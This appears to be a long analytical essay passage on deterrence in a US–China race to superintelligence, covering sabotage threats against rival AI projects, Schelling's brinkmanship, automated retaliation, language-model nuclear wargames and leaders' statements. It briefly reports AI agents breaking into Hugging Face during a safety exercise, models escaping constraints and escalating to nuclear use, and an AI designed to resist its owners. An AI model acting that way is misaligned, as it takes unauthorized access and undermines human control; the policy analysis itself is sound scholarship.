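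A delay may be too small a penalty to deter A. If sabotage reduces A's payoff from 4 to 3.5 by delaying it, A still does better than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, even if sabotage is certain. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr reach a similar conclusion by arguing that a state that gives in to the threat loses its program, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid one. In the payoff table, a sabotaged A would then still get 3, the same as for restraint, so racing could only help. The argument is weaker if a state that restrains can keep the rest of its AI industry, while one that races could lose much of that too.

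Mazarr also says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, point out that frontier development depends on a few enormous data centers that are hard to put underground, on companies with lax security, and on fragile supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money away from the racing state's research.

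They also argue that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence altogether. A threat directed at recursion might push a rival toward less risky methods. If the rival instead fortified its projects and refused all talks, other states would learn that its intentions were hostile. Delaney sets a similarly modest standard, counting Chinese sabotage as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months.

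Extra time might well be valuable if developers used it to make their systems safer. But it wouldn't give the rival much reason to hold back, and MAIM needs to do that to deter racing rather than merely slow it down. Abecassis concludes that the threat would have to include punishment, through attacks on non-AI targets or general hostilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of ballistic attacks and would become dangerously unstable.

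### Risking war with a nuclear power

A red line is meant to leave the rival with the last clear chance to avoid a clash. But if the rival crosses the line, the state that drew it still has to choose whether to carry out its threat. It could give up this choice by making its response automatic, but that has its own dangers. If it keeps the choice, the rival will wonder whether it would follow through.

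Suppose A has crossed the line while B is restraining. B can accept this and get 2, or it can sabotage A's project. Sabotage returns B to the mutual restraint payoff of 3 unless it starts a war, which is worth 0, the same as the crash. B should therefore sabotage the project only if the chance of war is below one in three. If war is worth −6, the chance has to be below one in nine.

Wildeford and Delaney think the risk would be considerable. The 2018 American nuclear posture review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data center would probably be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American threat as proof that ambiguity can deter. But if that threat protects the American power grid, it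 may also protect American data centers, which would weaken China's side of MAIM.

The main answer is that being dominated would be far worse than the 2 in the table. If living with A's superintelligence is worth −3 to B, and war is worth −6, B should attack whenever the chance of war is below two in three. MAIM's credibility therefore depends heavily on whether superintelligence would bring domination. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would, because China was only about six months behind when they wrote, could probably steal American models and might keep its nuclear weapons safe from an AI-enabled first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could quickly turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one.

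A government that feared second place this much would also be harder to scare out of a race. With these payoffs, B would yield only if it thought the chance of A racing was above one in four. When yielding is worth 2, that threshold is one in nine. Greater fear of second place therefore makes threats of sabotage more credible but makes it harder to win at chicken by looking determined.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr described a threat to sabotage a rival's project as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is unilateral and coercive, and that sabotage would be self-defense. They expect other governments to accept this view eventually, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Wildeford and Delaney observe that, for now, training an AI model is considered normal and legitimate, while firing missiles at a data center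 is considered unacceptable. Deterrence depends most on how the state under attack would see the sabotage, and a government that regarded its AI industry as legitimate would probably treat it as aggression.

Delaney tries to quantify the whole argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China expects this, he gives a 60% chance that it will sabotage American AI effectively enough to delay it by six months or more. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are personal judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising each by ten percentage points gives about 39%, and lowering each by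 ten gives 15%.

His reasons for expecting the United States to back down are mostly political. The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and a president could present a slowdown as a safety measure instead of a surrender. China would probably have to limit its own AI as well. But China has a history of "final warnings" that had little effect, so Washington might think it was bluffing. Delaney notes that sabotage might also seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

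Abecassis's last condition is that the rival responds to costs and benefits. He sees some support for MAIM here, since states are often averse to risk and a government might give up a project that would probably fail, even if the possible gains were enormous. But he also thinks fear or ambition could make leaders accept risks they would normally refuse, and that a government might let its companies continue because it feared any interference would make it lose the race.

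### Earlier lines or reassurance

Abecassis wants governments to draw the line much earlier, such as at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Foreign governments could monitor factories and large facilities more easily than an AI's ability to do research, and they would have more time to respond. The drawback is that everyone would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja aren't opposed to earlier lines, and say inspections could help states commit to them.

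A rival may assume that anything short of a precise line is allowed. If governments banned training runs above a certain size, companies could look for gains that didn't need larger runs. A vague line sets no fixed limit to work around, but as Schelling's example of West Berlin showed, it lets the side that drew it pretend nobody has crossed it. An early, precise line with inspections would be easier to enforce than a vague line around recursion, but it would require governments to give up much more, well before most of them were convinced of the danger.

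Several of MAIM's critics would rather reduce the fear that makes sabotage attractive. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while both keep up in AI and make their societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), a related RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller, also emphasizes resilience, as a way to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that making adversaries more confident that the United States wouldn't trample them might be enough to avert a preventive war.

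These proposals conflict with MAIM over whether to protect AI infrastructure. Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend it, while Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to stay visible and vulnerable. Protection discourages an attack by making it less likely to work, but it could also convince a frightened rival that it must attack before the protection is complete.

### What governments have declared

MAIM remains a proposal. Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the United States must make clear its position on destabilizing rival projects, implying that it had not yet done so. As of late November 2026, no official American or Chinese threat to sabotage or attack the other's AI projects was publicly known.

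The closest statement to a red line is from Victor Gao, who told a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Gao is vice-president of a think tank, the Centre for China and Globalisation, and doesn't speak for the government. According to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), he talked about strengthening China's own position and using open-source AI to challenge American dominance. He didn't name a trigger or threaten an attack.

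Chinese officials have described the dangers of AI and made threats, but they have not threatened a rival's AI project because of those dangers, as MAIM requires. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. A government with that fear might well consider sabotage, but naming a risk isn't a threat against anyone's project. The commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures unless the United States corrects its "wrong actions" against Chinese AI companies accused of stealing trade secrets. Pogled.info's Bulgarian report, *China calls on the US to correct its wrong actions against Chinese companies immediately*, shows that the ministry was defending companies' commercial rights. In July 2026 the state-run newspaper China Daily ran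 the headline *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), which also concerns sanctions.

American statements come no closer to a red line. President Trump said at the November 2026 APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's preferred word for AI in general. He was rejecting limits on American AI and made no threat against China's. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. The agreement was not recorded in a written statement, and it concerns how armies use AI, so either country could develop a superintelligence without breaking it.

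The same is true of the policies both governments announced in October, which are mainly about managing AI at home. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* describes Chinese guidelines on monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and an American task force with 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do.

Governments may be silent because they don't share MAIM's view of the situation. Mazarr thinks that American officials assume they can stay ahead, while Chinese experts don't expect a serious strategic disadvantage soon. Leaders may also want to keep their options open, as Reiter found they usually do with military commitments. Or a government could warn its rival in private, since only the rival needs to know. The lack of a public threat therefore doesn't prove that no government has made one, though it is hard to see how a widely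 understood MAIM regime could exist without anyone talking about it.

Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, after the Trump–Xi summit in late September. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The first AI threshold the two governments agree on may therefore be one for reporting an accident.

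## Automatic responses and threats that leave something to chance

If a rival doubts that a government would enforce its red line, the government can arrange a response that nobody has to choose.

A tripwire force, such as the American troops in Europe on Schelling's account, is the mildest form of automatic response. If the soldiers were killed, a president would still have to choose how to respond, under enormous pressure to fight.

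In 1960 Herman Kahn described a hypothetical doomsday machine that would take the decision to retaliate away from the president. A computer would set off a device able to destroy all human life if the enemy did some specified thing, such as exploding several nuclear weapons over the United States. The threat would be entirely credible because nobody could stop the computer from carrying it out. Kahn used the idea to show that credibility isn't enough. He thought the machine unacceptable because nobody could control it, and a single fault or misunderstanding would kill everyone.

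People most often compare Kahn's machine to a real Soviet system, Perimeter, nicknamed the "Dead Hand". According to the usual account, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the high command could not be reached, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a bunker. People still made the final decision, as Reiter stresses. Because the Soviet Union kept the system secret, its purpose was probably less to deter an attack than to take pressure off Soviet leaders, who could wait out a doubtful warning if they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths.

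An automatic response can also go off by mistake. Suppose the crash in the payoff table is worth −20 to each side instead of 0, and A has a device that is certain to cause it if B races. B then restrains, so A gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get by yielding. But if the device has a chance *m* of firing by accident, A's average payoff is 3 − 23*m*, which is better than 2 only if *m* is below about 4.3%. If the device has a 1% chance of misfiring each year, its cumulative chance of misfiring would pass that limit in the fifth year.

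This problem would probably be worse for an automatic system that sabotaged a rival's intelligence recursion, because a recursion is much harder to recognize from the outside than a nuclear explosion.

### A risk that neither side fully controls

Schelling's other method keeps the disaster uncertain. He thought that someone making a threat should normally say that he will act, because "we may act" admits that he is free not to. The exception is a threat whose outcome the threatener does not fully control. If a man in a rowing boat says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", his companion won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, his companion has a reason to row, because the boat might tip over whether or not anyone wants it to.

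Schelling thought chance enters international crises through false alarms, misread intentions, officers acting on delegated authority, and hurried decisions that depend on who happens to be in the room. He believed that a limited war frightens a great power partly because it might grow into a general one against both sides' wishes. On this view, the troops in Europe were a series of tripwires, each with a greater chance than the last of setting off a general war.

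The word "brinkmanship" is older than the meaning Schelling gave it. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had talked in a magazine interview about going "to the brink", and, as Arms Control Wonk (2017) recounts, the politician Adlai Stevenson turned the phrase into "brinkmanship". Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where someone who steps onto it may fall despite his best efforts and pull down the adversary roped to him. He objected to the picture of a cliff edge, where a person can look down and decide whether to jump.

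A small example shows why a threat to run a 5% risk of a crash can be credible when a threat of a certain crash is not. The crash payoff is still −20. If A threatens a certain crash and B races anyway, A gets 2 by accepting this and −20 by carrying out the threat, so B won't believe the threat. Now suppose A threatens a step that has a 5% chance of causing the crash and otherwise changes nothing. If B races, it has a 95% chance of getting 4 and a 5% chance of getting −20, for an average of 2.8. That is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so the risk is enough to deter B.

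Carrying out this smaller threat leaves A with an average of 0.9 instead of 2, a loss of 1.1, so the threat isn't credible by itself. But a penalty above 1.1 for backing down would be enough to make A go ahead. If the threat were a certain crash, the penalty would have to be above 22, and few leaders could face a punishment at home comparable to the destruction of their country.

The smaller threat also does less damage if A has misjudged its rival. Suppose there is a 10% chance that B will race whatever A threatens. Threatening a certain crash then gives A an average of 0.7, compared with 2 for making no threat and 2.79 for threatening a 5% risk of one. Schelling made the same point about war. If a government threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the enemy goes ahead anyway, the government still has "nineteen-to-one odds of getting off without general war".

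The worse the crash, the smaller the risk needed to deter B. With these payoffs, B is deterred if the risk is above 1/(4 − *C*), where *C* is the value B places on the crash. That threshold is about 4.2% when *C* is −20 and 25% in the original table, where *C* is 0. A 5% risk deters B only if B thinks the crash is worse than −16.

Compellence requires a risk that is already under way. Schelling imagined a black box with a roulette wheel inside, which spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner can't stop it until the other side has met his demands. He thought the tactic might be safer if the box was more automatic, since the other side would gain nothing by waiting for the owner to lose his nerve. But a 1% weekly risk adds up to nearly 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year, so the demand has to be one the other side can meet quickly.

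Whether governments have ever won through brinkmanship is uncertain. Reiter finds that nuclear-armed states have almost never done so. Numerical estimates from Dixit, McAdams and Skeath's (2023) model of the Cuban Missile Crisis suggest that it came very close to the brink. If so, the two sides did share a real risk, but that doesn't show that the risk made Khrushchev give way. A contributor to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* doubts that people kept believing in the theory at all, and says that it survived in syllabi and policies after the Cold War because it was already there.

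Schelling's own argument makes the theory hard to test. He noted that a person who survives one round of Russian roulette shouldn't conclude that it is safe. By the same reasoning, we can't tell from a long record of crises that ended peacefully whether each carried a small risk of war or none.

### Racing as brinkmanship

If racing toward superintelligence creates a risk of loss of control that would harm everyone, a state that keeps racing can pressure its rival without threatening anything. The rival shares the danger for as long as the race goes on, and may decide it is better to give way.

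The analogy fails because Schelling's black box stops when the other side complies, whereas a state that races to make its rival drop out intends to carry on afterwards. The rival's surrender therefore removes only part of the danger. With the settings described earlier, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at about 12% if one state races and 15% if both do. Suppose that when both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of being first, for an average payoff of 3. If catastrophe is valued at −20, B expects about −0.64 from yielding and −0.45 from racing, so it races. It would yield only if catastrophe were worse than about −26. If yielding removed the danger completely, B would get 2 by yielding and would do so.

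So the risk of losing control is poor leverage for a government that wants to race alone, but better leverage for one that wants a joint halt. The threat "We will go on until you agree that we both stop" is much closer to the black box, because agreement ends the danger for both sides. But the rival has to believe in the danger, and a government that deliberately raises it can lower it by spending more on safety, so the rival may wait for the government to do so.

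Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe officials who would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seems worse, and call racing under such odds "global Russian roulette". Those officials would take the gamble even if the rival never noticed, whereas a government using the risk as a tactic would need to draw the rival's attention to it. President Trump has done the opposite. His statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" fits a belief in the prize much better than an attempt to frighten Beijing with a shared disaster.

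### Giving the threat to an AI

AI might also be the device that carries out a threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that AGI could let countries make binding commitments, which would help both cooperation and coercion, and cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* among others. The paper doesn't explain how this would work, but the payoff table suggests one way. After a failed threat, A's leaders prefer a payoff of 2 to a crash. If they had given the decision to an AI they couldn't overrule, their change of mind would make no difference.

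An AI could do this more flexibly than Kahn's computer, which reacted to one crude signal. It could judge whether a rival had really crossed a complicated line, or scale its response to the offense. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, imagined such a system in *AI Arms and Influence*, a short essay for the Defence-in-Depth blog, and called it a "Universal Schelling Machine". He expects the speed of combat to push armies toward building one. To outsiders, the machine is a threat that leaves something to chance, since nobody knows how the AI will weigh its choices. Once its owner has switched it on without any means of interfering, it is also a commitment the owner can't reverse, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken.

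Payne sees some value in the uncertainty, which should make both sides think before provoking each other. But if both sides switch on such machines, he can't say at what point either would accept defeat, since the machines don't feel fear as people do. He also describes the opposite case, in which a self-driving car always stops for pedestrians, so people would step out in front of it whenever they liked. Jaguar Land Rover's concept car had cartoon-like eyes that looked at people waiting to cross, and Payne thinks the eyes make pedestrians doubt that the car will stop.

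The rival has to believe that the owner cannot recall the AI, which is difficult to prove with software because the owner could claim to have no override and secretly keep one. Letting the rival inspect the system would help, but it might also teach the rival how to defeat it, a dilemma that Schelling recognized for commitments in general. Some evidence suggests that survey respondents find automation frightening enough without such proof. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), a much longer study than his earlier one of the same title, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them.

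Unlike a steering wheel, the device could be tricked. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier AI systems, so a rival might get the AI to stand down, or a third party might get it to attack. A deeper problem is that an AI that will carry out a threat after its owners have changed their minds must be able to resist them. Deliberately building that ability creates a limited form of the loss of control that makes the race dangerous.

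### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In Payne's 2026 study, three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely modeled on the Cold War, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once. The scenarios included tests of an alliance, competition over resources and threats to a regime's survival, and 12 of the games had a deadline.

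On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. To include Schelling's element of chance, Payne gave the program a small probability of replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told that this was an accident.

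After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The most peaceful move was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose an extreme step short of full nuclear war, which the accident rule then escalated. Those two accidents illustrate Schelling's slope, but neither side yielded in time for the risk to work as a threat.

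Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of deterring it. The evidence in his comparison is thin, since it consists of the three games that models played against themselves:

| Game | How credible each side seemed | First nuclear use | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against itself | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against itself | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
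| Gemini against itself | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Claude's game was short and violent, as Payne says. But the pair with low credibility used nuclear weapons first, and one of the two pairs with high credibility played for the full 40 turns. Three games, each with a different model, can't separate the effect of credibility from differences between the models.

A better-supported result is that the value of credibility depends on what opponents believe a player will do. Opponents rated GPT-5.2 as highly reliable, but in games without a deadline it reliably held back, and it lost all four of those games against the other models. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six games out of eight. Payne warns that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

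These games are weak evidence about how states behave. The models had no country to lose, and the rules set up a contest with a winner. The models had also probably read a great deal of strategic theory in training, so one that reasons like Schelling may be repeating him. Payne himself thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. He cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The games are better evidence about what might happen if a government took a language model's advice or let it decide.

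In a RAND wargame published in 2020, human players commanded forces with many autonomous weapons in a future conflict in East Asia. The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players hadn't intended, whereas the escalation in Payne's games was mostly deliberate. RAND's result comes from a single game, but it suggests that humans who keep overall command may still lose control of the pace of a conflict.

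### Promises to keep humans in control

Governments have publicly moved away from automatic threats. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The unwritten understanding that Bessent described after the November 2026 summit is broader and covers military decisions made using AI in general. A government that makes such a promise gives up some credibility, since a person who has the last word can always back down, but it lowers the risk that a machine will start a war by mistake.

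The two governments may give up little by making this promise. If Reiter is right that leaders hate to lose their freedom to stay out of a war, they would have kept humans in control anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions whether every nuclear power would hold to such a limit, and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It cites the Dead Hand, also called Perimeter, as a precedent. That system also shows how loosely the promise is worded, because it might have satisfied a promise of human control if officers in a bunker had the final say.

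Nobody can easily check whether a rival has kept a promise not to automate its command system. But a government that wanted to frighten its rival with an automatic response would have to reveal it, and so break the promise in public. A government might still automate in secret for other reasons, such as speed or fear of a first strike that kills its leaders.

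## Professing not to fear an AI catastrophe

A government that won't let a machine carry out its threats can instead try to make them believable by convincing its rival that its leaders fear an AI catastrophe less than sensible people would.

### Madness as a bargaining tool

Throwing away the steering wheel is one example of Kahn's "rationality of irrationality". In a 2017 New Statesman article, the historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman mentions another, in which a driver pretends to be drunk. Kahn developed the comparison with the game of chicken in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. According to a review that year in The New York Review of Books, he argued that a side desperate to settle without any risk "is likely to get a very bad bargain". But he also thought that war might become very likely if governments kept playing chicken.

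Daniel Ellsberg, the strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, gave a lecture in Boston in 1959 called "The Political Uses of Madness". His main example was Hitler, who won concessions in the 1930s partly because other governments thought he might carry out wild threats.

Richard Nixon called his version the "madman theory". Freedman writes that Nixon told his chief of staff they would "slip the word" to North Vietnam that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. The United States then quietly raised its nuclear alert level, enough for the Soviet Union and North Vietnam to notice but not enough to scare Americans. Freedman sees no evidence that this had much effect on North Vietnam, and Reiter also counts it as a failure.

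Freedman's general objection is that a leader who can turn madness on and off isn't credible, while one who really is mad is dangerous. Donald Trump's threats against North Korea in 2017 show how hard it is to judge the results of such threats. North Korea replied with an unusually specific threat to Guam, which suggested that it felt it needed to strengthen its deterrent. The crisis seemed to calm down, but North Korea then fired a missile over Japan, perhaps to show that Trump hadn't cowed it.

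Statistical work gives the theory limited support. The political scientist Roseanne McManus used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness, and found that such a reputation makes it harder to deter challenges in general and sometimes hurts in a crisis, though it may help under certain conditions. In another paper, she argued that the most useful kind of madness is an extreme attachment to one issue in a leader who otherwise calculates normally. Joshua Schwartz later ran five survey experiments and found that seeming mad gives a leader limited bargaining advantages abroad but significantly reduces support among voters at home. Leaders with a reputation for madness may also provoke challenges for other reasons, which could partly explain McManus's result. Schwartz's experiments avoid this problem, but his respondents were reading about imaginary crises.

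### Indifference in the payoff table

In the payoff table, A fears the crash because it is worth 0 to A, while yielding is worth 2. Suppose B becomes convinced that A values the crash at 2.5. B then expects A to race whatever B does, because racing gives A 4 rather than 3 if B restrains, and 2.5 rather than 2 if B races. So B restrains and gets 2, and A gets 4.

Even a small suspicion that A doesn't mind the crash can be enough to make B yield. Suppose B thinks that an A that feared the crash would race one time in four, which is below B's threshold for yielding of one in three. If B also thinks there is a one in nine chance that A doesn't mind the crash and is therefore sure to race, the total chance that A will race reaches one in three. Any greater suspicion should make B yield.

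Unlike a driver without a steering wheel, A can still swerve. If B races anyway, A does better to back down, because its real payoffs haven't changed. B should also be skeptical of mere words, because a government that fears the crash gains by claiming that it doesn't and gives up nothing by saying so.

The tactic fails completely if B doesn't fear the crash either. If both sides value the crash at 2.5, both race, and each expects a payoff of 2.5. If they have underestimated the danger and the crash is really worth 0, each gets 0.

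A leader in an AI race can seem undeterred by catastrophe just by seeming to doubt that it is likely, whereas in a nuclear crisis he would have to seem mad, because nobody doubts what the weapons do. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a catastrophe is worth −20 and that two racing states that avoid one get an average of 3 each. A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% values mutual racing at −0.45, so he would rather yield and get 2. But a leader who puts the chance below about 4.3% expects more than 2 from mutual racing. If he also thinks yielding would be safe, he races whatever his rival does, even though he cares about his country's survival as much as anyone. His rival can't frighten him into yielding by racing, but it might persuade him with evidence that the risk is higher.

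### What American leaders have said

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, said that those who build AI believe it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at over 10%. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development.

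The conservative news site RedState (2026) reported that Trump responded on Truth Social on September 14, describing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and saying that only China was happy about it. He claimed that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’: Trump advocates for AI amid ‘doomsday’ warnings* collected other posts from around the same time, in which he called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax and said the people spreading it were the same ones who had warned about climate change.

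CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes two senior Republicans who made different arguments. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing regulations into law would mean losing the race to China, "a threat to every single American". Senator Ted Cruz said that "if there are gonna be killer robots", he would rather they were American than Chinese.

All three arguments favor racing, but they change different numbers in the table. Trump denies that there will be a crash. Johnson makes yielding look worse. Cruz treats the killer robots as possible whoever builds them, so yielding to China wouldn't bring safety. Only Trump's position resembles indifference to the crash, and he was dismissing the danger rather than boasting that he could live with it.

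By November he sounded more cautious. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he called superintelligence "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and said "we have to be careful", according to VOA. The Chinese-language World Journal reports that he had also told CBS he wasn't against guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the United States second to China. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), recounts that Trump said on November 20, the day after meeting Xi, that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". The Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

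Trump's September posts may have been a bargaining tactic, since he clearly thinks of AI as a contest with China, but the evidence is thin and the tactic would be a strange one. Nixon wanted a frightening message to reach North Vietnam without alarming Americans, whereas Trump addressed Americans, threatened "Traitors, and Leakers" and demanded nothing of Beijing. He also said that the United States was leading and would stay ahead, which may have been meant to discourage China, but a president would tell voters the same thing. If he hoped to look immovable, he undid some of that effect two months later by talking about joint guardrails.

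Sincere doubt explains the posts better. In Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, Johnson explains the word "hoax" by saying that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Trump compared the warnings to others he has long dismissed and was openly puzzled that industry leaders would ask for rules that might bankrupt them. A person can doubt that AI will take over while worrying about what people will do with it. In June the administration blocked foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds, which suggests that it took their capabilities seriously. Leia Wang, a Carnegie Endowment scholar quoted by CBS News, says the US government does think AI is risky but is mainly concerned with technological competition when it deals with China.

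Domestic politics probably explains much of the tone. Trump presented the warnings as an attack by familiar enemies, listing them with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. But if he had cared only about votes, he might have agreed with the critics instead of defending AI companies. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* cites an August survey in which 75% of the public opposed data center development in their communities, and Truthout's *Trump Claims the Only AI “Guardrail” Needed Is Himself* says that many Republican lawmakers feared AI would cost them votes in the midterm elections. He could still have been trying to discredit the warnings before they did more damage.

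The case that these arguments are lobbying is strongest for the one about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the fear of Chinese competition since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on facial recognition would make American companies fall behind. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. The article also acknowledges that some people who make this argument believe it.

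Johnson's argument closely follows that older one. Trump's denial is harder to explain by lobbying, because he was contradicting the heads of three leading AI companies. He also mocked one of them, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for now acting like a "perfect little angel". Other financial interests still favored faster development. Trump's financial disclosures show purchases of millions of dollars' worth of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies that profit from AI. Elon Musk put nearly $500 million into Republican campaigns in 2026, according to an opinion article in The Business Times, but he also endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, so it is hard to say which position on catastrophe his donations would have favored.

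### What Chinese leaders have said

China's leaders have taken almost the opposite line in public. They say losing control of AI is a real danger, but they refuse to let that danger slow them down.

In June 2026 Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control". In July he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must work together to keep AI under human control, and Xinhua's commentator listed risk awareness and keeping AI safe and controllable as the second of the speech's four points. A week later, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published a commentary titled *Who Should Take the Blame for a Possible AI Loss of Control?*. The author cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and blamed the American market-led approach for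 paying too little attention to safety. But he argued for improving governance while continuing to develop and use AI.

*Qiushi* itself went further on November 16, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. An article signed Qing Yuan warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" (the Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "intelligence burst") and threaten human survival. *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), a digest on the journal's website, adds that frontier models have already shown signs of escaping human constraints and that no country can handle the resulting risks alone. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the Qing Yuan article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

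The article may be less significant than it looks. It doesn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Xi didn't write it, and his own article in that issue was about the Asia-Pacific, according to Xinhua's *Xi's article on jointly building Asia-Pacific community with shared future* (2026).

Other official voices reject American fears about AI. When Amodei proposed that democracies keep as large a lead as possible so that they would have room to slow down, China's foreign ministry objected to "narratives of threat". In late November *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, mocked a New York Times opinion article that predicted a Chinese panic over AI. In December Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said that development is the main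 thing and that China shouldn't restrict it because of one worry or another. He would restrict only systems that can change their own goals or go beyond the limits set in their design, according to *Chinese Experts Reject Western Calls to Slow AI Development*, a Russian report. Hubinger worries about roughly the same systems, so the two may disagree less about whether such systems would be dangerous than about whether companies are close to building them.

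Professed fear of a catastrophe is an odd tactic in a game of chicken, because it invites the other side to race. A government that valued the crash at −20 should yield once it thought the chance of American racing was above about 4.3%, and nobody in Beijing could think the chance was that low. So if Chinese leaders believed everything in the *Qiushi* article, and thought that their own restraint would avert the danger, they should already be holding back. Since they aren't, they presumably doubt one of these things, or don't see themselves as racing for superintelligence. In written testimony to Congress about the whole AI chain from chips to applications, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful tool, not to reach AGI (Chan 2026).

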